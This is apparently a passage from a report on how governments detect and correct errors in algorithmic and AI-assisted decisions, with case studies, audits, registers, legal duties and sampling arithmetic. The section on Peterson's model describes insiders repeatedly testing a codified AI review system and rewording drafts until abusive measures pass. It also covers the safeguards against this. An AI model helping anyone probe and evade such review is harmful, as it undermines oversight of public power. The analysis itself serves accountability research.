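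In the most recent experiment on public services, however, 2,483 people in the Netherlands held a public body no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*). They held the body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had, which gives agencies a political reason to buy software rather than build it.

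The Dutch participants had lived through a national scandal about a risk score, which might explain the difference. The way researchers ask about blame also matters. In experiments by Minjoo Joo, people who thought an AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, they blamed the company behind it less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Voting is closer to rating each party separately, because a voter who blames both the program and the minister can still vote against the minister.

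Newer evidence suggests that blame may instead fall on the person who works with the AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments about mistakes in bank lending, with about 1,800 participants in total. In the first, people imagined processing loans with either a human colleague or an AI system, in a team that had discriminated against applicants. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In the other three, the person's share of responsibility was 9 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate, including when participants judged somebody else. These effects are small to moderately large (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). People seemed to think that the AI had less freedom to act differently, so they held the human more responsible.

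A bank's loan officer is more like Joan's caseworker than like a minister. If people blame the caseworker more, they may blame the government less. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020) tested whether blame shifts away from politicians in this way. It had 1,105 American adults read about failures in federal loans and food inspections. When participants could identify a responsible administrator, they tended to blame the incumbent politician less and were more willing to vote for him. The study did not involve AI, but the two results together suggest that requiring an official to approve every model output could protect ministers in elections, even if voters don't accept blaming the computer as an excuse.

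### The Dutch election of 2021

Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal on 15 January 2021. An election was already due in March, so the cabinet gave up little time in office by resigning, and it stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte's party, the VVD, came first again, with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The four governing parties together gained two seats and formed another coalition in January 2022.

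Dutch voters may still have cared about the scandal. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and we don't know how many seats the VVD would have won without the scandal. Voters who wanted to punish a party also had trouble deciding which one to blame. Parliament had backed tough action against fraud, and Labour, by then in opposition, had governed with Rutte from 2012 to 2017. Its leader, Lodewijk Asscher, had been social affairs minister in those years and resigned as party leader the day before the cabinet resigned.

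The people harmed were too few to change the election result by themselves. A seat took about 69,500 votes, and the government later recognised 43,000 parents as victims. Only Dutch nationals can vote for parliament, so people who got a higher risk score because they weren't Dutch had no vote.

Some voters did reward the politicians who had exposed the scandal. More than 340,000 people voted for Pieter Omtzigt personally, enough for almost five seats, although his party was in the coalition and lost seats overall. The Socialist Party of Renske Leijten, who had also helped expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9. Omtzigt then founded a party that campaigned for better government and won 20 seats in November 2023, but lost all of them two years later. So voters may respond late and only briefly, although people had many other reasons to vote for or against Omtzigt.

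### Australia's change of government

Australian voters had a chance to stop Robodebt in May 2019, after more than two years of public criticism of the scheme. They re-elected the Coalition, the conservative alliance that had introduced it. Six months later, the government gave up income averaging because it was about to lose in court.

Robodebt harmed over 440,000 people, or nearly 3 per cent of registered voters in Australia, where voting is compulsory. They far outnumbered the Dutch parents, but the government still won re-election in 2019. Many may not have known then that their debts were unlawful, since the Federal Court had not yet ruled.

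In May 2022 the Coalition lost to Labor, which had promised a royal commission and set one up that August. The election came too late to stop the error, but it helped in finding out who was responsible. Scott Morrison, the outgoing prime minister, had been social services minister in 2015, when the proposal went to Cabinet, so a re-elected Coalition would have had little reason to investigate its own leader.

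We can't infer that Robodebt decided the election. Labor's share of first-preference votes fell slightly, to under 33 per cent, and voters were also thinking about the pandemic, climate policy and Morrison himself. But a change of government can expose an old error whatever caused the change, because the new ministers control the files and have no reason to protect their predecessors.

An incoming government has a strong motive to expose an error only if its opponents alone were responsible. Governments led by both main British parties owned the Post Office while it defended Horizon, so the change of government in 2010 gave nobody a strong motive to open the files.

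### What a successor can do with the system

The new government inherits its predecessor's software as well as its files. Peterson built a formal model of what might happen if that government wants to escape legal constraints. It has three stages:

1. Laws, budgets and staffing determine the safeguards.
2. A legislature or agency decides how much official work to pass through AI-assisted review (scale), and how far to standardise the criteria by which this review passes or flags an action (codification). It weighs better administration against the cost and the risk of later abuse.
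3. A successor takes over. With some probability he is an autocrat, and otherwise he is a democrat who respects the constraints he inherits.

An autocrat can abuse power openly or look for legally doubtful actions that will pass review. Standard procedures and good records make open abuse easier to detect and reverse. But they also make review predictable, so the autocrat's staff can submit a draft, see what gets flagged, reword it and try again.

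Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful measure that passes and stays in force long enough to matter. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the staff can make only 20 attempts, the chance falls to 18 per cent. If courts quickly reverse half of the measures that would otherwise last, it is 39 per cent after 100 attempts. Peterson includes both safeguards and a third, which is to keep the people who evaluate drafts separate from those who carry them out.

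In the simplest version of the model, the chance that an autocrat succeeds by either route is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

Here F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, x is scale and s is codification. The term μ₀ covers weaknesses that exist without the standardised system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit that system. The table uses invented values, with μ₀ = 0 and ηx = 0.4:

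| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 18% | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

Codification at first makes the country safer by preventing a lot of open abuse. Once little open abuse is left to prevent, more codification mainly helps insiders learn what will pass. Agencies can't easily stop at the safest point. As they put more cases through the system, they run out of staff to judge the doubtful ones individually and have to standardise further. A budget crisis can therefore push a government past the danger point, and later governments may undo only part of the change because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

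An autocrat who wanted to use a traditional regulator against his opponents would need many officials to apply the rules selectively. Some would refuse, and others would talk to a reporter. A language model that writes a plausible justification for each case makes him much less dependent on these officials.

Peterson derives these results from assumptions, not from data on any real government, so they show that the danger is possible but not how likely it is. Clearer rules could also reduce the number of legally doubtful actions, and he accepts that the effect would disappear if that number fell fast enough. An autocrat with a majority in parliament may simply change the law.

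In Peterson's model, records that help outsiders check decisions always reduce the risk, while stable criteria that insiders can test repeatedly increase it, so the model isn't an argument against keeping records. An autocrat could use unlimited trial runs on the program that approves new eligibility rules, but would have no use for a saved copy of Joan's benefit calculation.

### Matching voters' names and signatures

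An election can remove a government only if eligible people can vote, and election offices use model outputs to help decide who is eligible. They compare voter rolls with other databases to find non-citizens and people registered twice, and some use software to compare signatures on postal ballots.

Suppose a state's roll contains 10 million eligible voters and 1,000 non-citizens. A matching program that is 99.9 per cent specific wrongly flags one in every 1,000 eligible voters, or 10,000 people. If it also finds 950 of the non-citizens, it has flagged 10,950 people, and 91 per cent of them are eligible. That share is high despite the program's accuracy because the roll contains so few non-citizens.

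Searching voter rolls for duplicate registrations has the same problem. Among 1,000 voters with the same name and birth dates spread over 50 years, we should expect around 27 matches between different people, because there are 499,500 possible pairs and about one in 18,250 shares a birth date. Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated in *One Person, One Vote* (2020) that if American states cancelled the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date, they could block about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote they prevented.

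Signatures are harder to compare than birth dates because people don't sign the same way every time. In an experiment by Moshe Kam and colleagues (2001), untrained people wrongly rejected 26 per cent of genuine signatures, and professional document examiners rejected 7 per cent. Election staff usually have some training, so their error rate may lie in between. In 2020 Clark County, Nevada, let a machine accept the signatures it could match, about 30 per cent of them, and staff examined the rest. The machine might have accepted a forgery, but it couldn't reject a real voter's ballot by itself. Nevada also contacts voters whose signatures staff doubt and gives them a few days to confirm their identity.

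### Citizenship checks before the 2026 midterms

The largest recent test of voter matching involves Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a federal tool that American agencies had long used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration connected it to Social Security records and let states upload their entire voter rolls. A new government thus repurposed a system it had inherited, but it did so openly, not by the hidden route Peterson describes.

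ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that seven states with about 35 million registered voters had identified roughly 4,200 people as non-citizens with SAVE. Even if all 4,200 were really citizens, the tool would have wrongly flagged only about 0.012 per cent of voters, far fewer than in the example above. But local officials found many citizens on the lists:

| County | Voters SAVE flagged | What later checks found |
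|---|---|---|
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |
| St Louis, Missouri | 691 | 133 still on the list after SAVE got better data |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 were eligible |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 were citizens, 14 had said they were not, 58 unresolved |

The errors mostly affect people born abroad, who often get a Social Security number before they become citizens. Their Social Security record may never be updated to show their citizenship. SAVE checks that record first and then searches other databases, where it can't always find the same person.

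Denton's figures also show why it is hard to give a single error rate. At least 12 of the 84 people flagged there (14 per cent) were citizens, but the share would be 83 per cent if everyone in the unresolved group were a citizen too. The county removed people who didn't reply in time, although a missing reply doesn't prove that someone isn't a citizen. In Travis County, which includes most of Austin, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's public safety department. The county later put the number at 65, according to The Washington Times (2026).

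The government's own accuracy figure for SAVE fell from 99 per cent in 2024 to 98 per cent in 2025. The figure covers only the cases that staff check by hand, so it doesn't mean that SAVE wrongly flags 2 per cent of all voters. The agency that runs SAVE says that more complex cases and the loss of experienced employees made its work harder. It also says states are responsible for deciding what to do with the results.

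Federal officials have used unverified matches as evidence of a wider problem. In December 2025 an assistant attorney general said that checks of 47.5 million voter records had found "several thousand" non-citizens. The Justice Department declined to comment when NPR asked whether these were confirmed cases (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

Missouri corrected many of its errors within about two months, much faster than errors were corrected in any of the three scandals. In November 2025 the state told counties to make voters flagged by SAVE temporarily unable to vote. Brianna Lennon, the Boone County clerk, found that her list included a man whom one of her staff had registered at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties objected to the use of SAVE, and in January the state sent shorter lists and told counties to restore the people wrongly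 flagged. The clerks could catch the errors because they had their own paper records and knew some of the voters. This is close to what Tocqueville hoped for from local officials, and it would have been impossible if one national office had managed the roll with the same data.

Two months is still too long just before an election, because a voter can't cast a missed vote later. Some states give people a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspend them at once, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, which leaves some time to fix mistakes. In June a federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE, but in September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use it again while the case continues. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship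 checks* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the judge's order also prevented checks on individual voters, which the law permits during those 90 days.

Two days before early voting began in North Carolina, nearly 1,400 flagged voters got letters asking for proof of citizenship, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The state's election board confirmed that citizens could still vote while it looked into their cases, but some recipients may have stayed at home. Alaska marked more than 3,000 people inactive before its August primary and later restored hundreds of them.

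Federal law doesn't require documents to prove citizenship, but some states now require them for state and local elections. Utah sent ballots with only the federal races to more than 4,000 people who had not answered its letters. Unless they bring proof to a polling place on election day, they can't vote for or against the state legislators who made the rule.

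## Audits, registers and legal duties of human review

Newspapers, courts and voters usually act after an error has done harm. Missouri's clerks acted sooner on the voter lists because they had their own records and it was their job to check the lists. Governments can build similar checks into the routine work of any agency that relies on software, though each check costs money and helps with only some of the five stages of correction.

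### Keeping prompts and outputs

For the first stage, the agency logs what it gave the model, what the model produced and what the official changed. Storage is cheap. A sixty-page file contains about 30,000 words, or less than 200 kilobytes of plain text, so 10,000 such files would need about 2 gigabytes. The agency spends more on keeping such sensitive material secure and finding the right file years later.

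The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets minimum requirements for what it calls high-risk systems, which include many of those that help decide who gets benefits or asylum. These systems must log events automatically, and the agencies that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short. In the Robodebt, Dutch childcare and Horizon cases, between two and a half and eleven years passed from the first documented warning to the halt. An agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted most of the evidence before anyone asked for it. Agencies should keep logs at least as long as someone can still challenge the decision or claim compensation. Data protection law pushes agencies to delete personal data they no longer need, so legislators would have to set the longer period explicitly.

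"Events" is also vague. An agency might log that a caseworker requested a summary at 10.42 without saving the summary. The Bellingham investigation was possible only because the city had the full text of the chats.

### What the registers leave out

A public register lists the algorithms that agencies use and what they use them for. It helps with detection because a reporter or lawyer who reads it learns that there is something to ask about. Joan Pike couldn't use it to find out whether a model had summarised her file.

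Britain's central government has to publish its register entries in a set format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. The total has since reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article says the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or any tool a department identified later.

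Agencies can also withhold information. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts that publication might harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game a process. Each reason is sensible, but an agency could use all three to keep a fraud score secret.

Britain's Government Digital Service evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. Trust is a poor measure of how well a register helps people correct the government, because an honest record of a bad system should reduce trust. Counting the errors that outsiders found after reading a record would be more useful. Somebody also has to chase departments for missing entries, and the government has since abolished the department that ran the scheme. In October the Science and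 Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) warned that the abolition had added to doubts about who leads the government's digital work.

The Dutch register is much larger. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, and 513 organisations had joined. Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Rotterdam 28, while Deventer had joined but published none. One ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that it planned to register all its "impactful" algorithms by the end of 2026, and that its estimate of their number might change.

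The Dutch register includes entries from hundreds of municipalities, so having twelve times as many entries as Britain's doesn't necessarily mean the Netherlands is twelve times as open. We also can't tell how complete either register is without knowing how many algorithms each government uses.

### What the Dutch auditors found

State auditors can ask agencies for that number. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, were in the public register. That share slightly understates the register's coverage, because the 433 included experiments and abandoned systems. Tweakers' *Rekenkamer* reports that 120 were in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered only 18 per cent of those 120.

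For 54 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations could not show that they had weighed the risks. For 35 per cent, they didn't know whether the system was performing as expected, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand, which makes failure hard to notice.

Agencies often end systems for reasons other than poor performance. They said that 58 per cent of the 141 systems they had ended had performed as expected or better, and some ended for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, also pointed out that agencies assess the risk of their own systems. They have an incentive to call a system minimal-risk to avoid the stricter requirements.

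The Netherlands Court of Audit had examined nine algorithms more closely two years earlier and found that three met all its basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone could have altered a record without being identified. Two had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. One of these, the office that handles identity data, could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly.

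An audit can detect such faults and make a minister answer for them, but auditors can't order an agency to change. The state secretary for digitisation promised to act at once on the 2022 findings, but the Court called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined the police again in 2026. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covered iTrechter, a program that searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for patterns that might indicate crime. The auditors tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. A prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. Other agencies could copy this time limit so that a faulty rule lapses unless somebody argues for keeping it.

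But the auditors examined profiles that a motorway team uses, and found that the police didn't record what each hit led to, so nobody could work out how many hits officers had followed up or how many had been useful. The police had also never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. In response to questions from members of parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) adds that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. About half the profiles lacked an explicit reason why the personal data was necessary. The 2022 audit covered a different police system, so we can't tell whether that audit improved this system.

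The Court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to a letter to parliament from a junior interior minister (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in use in 2024. Its published checklist may do more good than the audits if agencies use it before they are audited.

Stopping a bad system also has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Auditors should therefore also look at whatever replaces the system they criticised.

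### Ombudsmen and the need for notice

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies free of charge and can notice when many people complain of the same thing. The Dutch and Australian ombudsmen can also start an investigation themselves. But ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy. In December 2024, the British government refused to pay the compensation its parliamentary ombudsman had recommended for women who had received late notice of a higher pension age. The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 report on childcare benefits changed little for two years, and Australian departments misled the ombudsman about Robodebt. Asking for raw records rather than an explanation makes an ombudsman harder to mislead.

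People also have to know that something is wrong before they can complain. The Dutch auditors describe people who have a criminal record because the authorities registered someone else's conviction under their name. Nobody tells them when a record is created or extended, so they often find out only when they can't get a certificate of good conduct or can't travel freely. The minister told parliament in November 2025 that the authorities had detained people in cases involving a wrongly registered name. The Court wants the ministry to inform people whenever their record changes.

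These are errors in a database, but a letter could do the same for an applicant whose interview a model has summarised.

### Legal duties in Canada and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2020. A department must answer a long questionnaire before it uses software to make or support a decision about someone. The answers produce a risk score that puts the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, where harm would be hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish this assessment, tell people that software will play a part, and explain the decision afterwards.

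Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the scoring is open to the problem Irrgang described. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for precautions can also take 15 per cent off its risk score. A system that scores 55 per cent then falls to about 47 per cent (0.85 × 55). This moves it from the third level, which starts above 50 per cent, to the second, where software may decide without a person. The reduction rewards careful departments, but it also means precautions on paper can replace a human decision.

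Four articles of the EU's AI Act matter most here:

- Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It mentions automation bias by name.
- Article 26 requires agencies to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Agencies also have to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.
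- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess, before first use, whose fundamental rights the system could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain.
- Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 26 comes closest to giving reviewers what the experiments suggest they need, though it doesn't set a minimum time per case or require them to open the original file. Article 86 goes further than the older right to an explanation that the EU's highest court has enforced, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

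The Act has two large gaps. First, a system that carries out only a preparatory task can avoid the high-risk category unless it profiles people, and a supplier could argue that summarising a file is preparatory. Second, the Act doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging formula or the program that counted Joan's wages twice. Canada's directive covers both preparatory systems and rule-based software.

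Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they already had. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards weren't ready, and agencies that guess at a standard may well waste money. But many agencies are choosing their language models now, before they have to meet any of these duties.

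### British and American rules

| | When a person has to be involved | What the affected person can demand | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Final decision on the two highest risk levels | Notice and an explanation | Impact assessments |
| EU (from December 2027) | Oversight of every high-risk system | Notice and an explanation | A database of high-risk systems, part of it closed |
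| UK | On request, after a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to object and a human review of such decisions | Algorithm records from central government |
| US federal agencies | Oversight of "high-impact" uses | Human review or an appeal, where appropriate | A yearly inventory of AI uses |

The British safeguards come from data protection law, which parliament amended in 2025. They depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Joan's caseworker signed the refusal, so the agency would say that the caseworker was meaningfully involved.

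Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejects this reasoning in its September 2026 announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It says that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself amount to meaningful involvement, and that AI use endangers people's right to an effective remedy. The committee wants agencies to say when and how they use AI in decisions that significantly affect people. Mondaq adds that people should receive enough information to challenge an automated decision effectively, and that high-risk systems should need approval before use. The committee also wants to spread responsibility along the supply chain, because current law puts most of it on the organisation that uses the AI and little on the company that designed it.

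The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that the difficulties for privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The legislation may be adequate, but people who complain to the same regulator about access to records already wait months, so powers it lacks the staff to use would help few people.

The American rules are in a White House memorandum of April 2025, which gave agencies a year to test their high-impact AI systems, assess the effects, train the staff who use them and arrange human oversight and appeals. An AI use counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. An agency could argue that an AI summary is only background reading and therefore not high-impact, much as the European rules exempt preparatory tasks. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements. A president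 can replace the memorandum without Congress, and the memorandum itself replaced a Biden one that was about a year old.

There seems to be no study comparing how many wrong decisions agencies made before and after any of these rules took effect. The rules may help, but the case for them rests mainly on reasoning and on the failures that led to them.

### How many outputs to check

Legal duties of oversight rarely specify how many outputs somebody should compare with the original documents. The Home Office's spot checks of asylum summaries covered 0.3 per cent, or 30 in every 10,000. Suppose a particular fault, such as a wrong date of arrival, occurs in 1 per cent of summaries. The chance that it appears even once among the 30 is

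1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

So 100 applicants have the fault in their files, and there is a 74 per cent chance that the experts never come across it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, they need n checks, where 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 checks, or about 300. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the frequency of the fault, so a fault in one summary out of 1,000 would need about 3,000. The number of checks barely depends on how many summaries there are, so 300 would work almost as well for 100,000 summaries as for 10,000. A fixed percentage is therefore a bad way to set the sample size.

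This assumes that the experts recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, they need about 600 checks.

In the Home Office's pilot, a transcript took 72 minutes without a summary. If each check takes that long, 300 checks take 360 hours. The tool saves 23 minutes a case, or about 3,830 hours over 10,000 cases, so the checks would use roughly 9 per cent of the time saved.

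Random checks are a slow way to find a fault that affects only one kind of case. Suppose Joan's agency makes 500,000 payment decisions a month and counts wages twice in 2,000 of them. A random sample of 300 has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the faulty decisions. An auditor who picked ten claimants with a corrected pay figure would find the fault in all ten. She could learn where to look from successful appeals, payments that suddenly fall to zero, or a list of rules that programmers had recently changed.

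Targeted checks find only the faults that somebody already suspects, and they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate because the auditor chose unusual cases. An agency also needs random checks to find faults that nobody expected. When either kind of check finds a fault, the agency should search all its records for the same pattern. Otherwise it will correct one case and leave the other 1,999 uncorrected, as Joan's tribunal did.

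### Planted errors and blind second opinions

Sampling measures how often the model is wrong, but the agency also needs to know how often its staff notice the errors. Airports run a similar check on baggage screeners, using software that sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon into an X-ray picture and records whether the screener spots it.

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Reading a model's summary is a different task, but if the same effect applies, caseworkers will become worse at catching the model's mistakes as it improves and its mistakes become rarer.

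An agency could plant errors in the summaries of closed cases and mix those cases into the normal workload. Suppose caseworkers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70 per cent. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent. If they also caught 630 genuine errors in the same period, there were probably about 900 in total, of which about 270 got through. Officials in the pilot took 49 minutes a case with a summary, so the 50 closed cases would take about 41 hours.

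The estimate is right only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. A false date is easier to spot than a missing phone call, and a manager who wants a good result will prefer false dates. Auditors should therefore choose the errors, ideally by copying mistakes that earlier checks found. Staff may also resent the test, especially if managers use it to discipline them. Researchers have planted errors in experiments with caseworkers, but there seems to be no published evidence on whether agencies catch more mistakes when they routinely plant errors.

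In a blind second opinion, another official decides the case from the original file without seeing the model's output or her colleague's decision, which reduces shared error. In the Los Angeles figures for easy questions, caseworkers are wrong about 70 per cent of the time when they see a wrong suggestion and 25 per cent of the time when they don't. If nothing else links their answers, two caseworkers who see the same wrong suggestion will both be wrong about 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with about 18 per cent (0.7 × 0.25) if only the first sees it.

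Even experts need to work without knowing each other's conclusions. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) gave five experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had judged to be a match years earlier, but led them to believe that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their minds. The sample was very small, but the examiners were reviewing their own work.

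A blind second opinion costs as much as deciding the case again, so an agency can afford it only for a small random share of cases and for decisions it can't undo, such as sending someone back to a country where she may be in danger. Two officials often disagree even without a model, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the model was wrong. The agency should first measure how often officials disagree without the model, then check whether using it makes disagreement more common.

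### When safeguards become paperwork

Critics of all these measures think agencies will comply on paper and change nothing. Peterson cites research on auditing which found that demands for objectivity often produce systems that are easier to check against formal requirements than to judge on their substance, and officials then work towards whatever the auditor measures.

Australian government agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many agencies had not made their statements easy to find or informative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). An agency can also state that it uses AI responsibly without checking any of the outputs.

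Written advice and risk assessments that fail to prevent an error can still help show who was responsible for it, and they are more useful for this than for detecting errors. The lawyers' advice of December 2014 did not stop Robodebt, but because it was in writing, the Royal Commission could establish what the department had known. If officials ignore a risk assessment, it may likewise help investigators identify who ignored it.

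Numbers are harder to fake than statements, particularly when outsiders collect them. An agency that had to publish its error rate from random checks, and the share of planted errors its staff caught, would struggle to look good unless staff read the files. It could still choose easy cases or define errors narrowly, so auditors would need to repeat some of the checks.

Paperwork also takes time that staff could spend checking. If caseworkers fill in a ten-minute form for each of 10,000 cases to confirm that they reviewed the summary, the forms take 1,667 hours. In that time, officials could compare nearly 1,400 summaries with the full transcripts.
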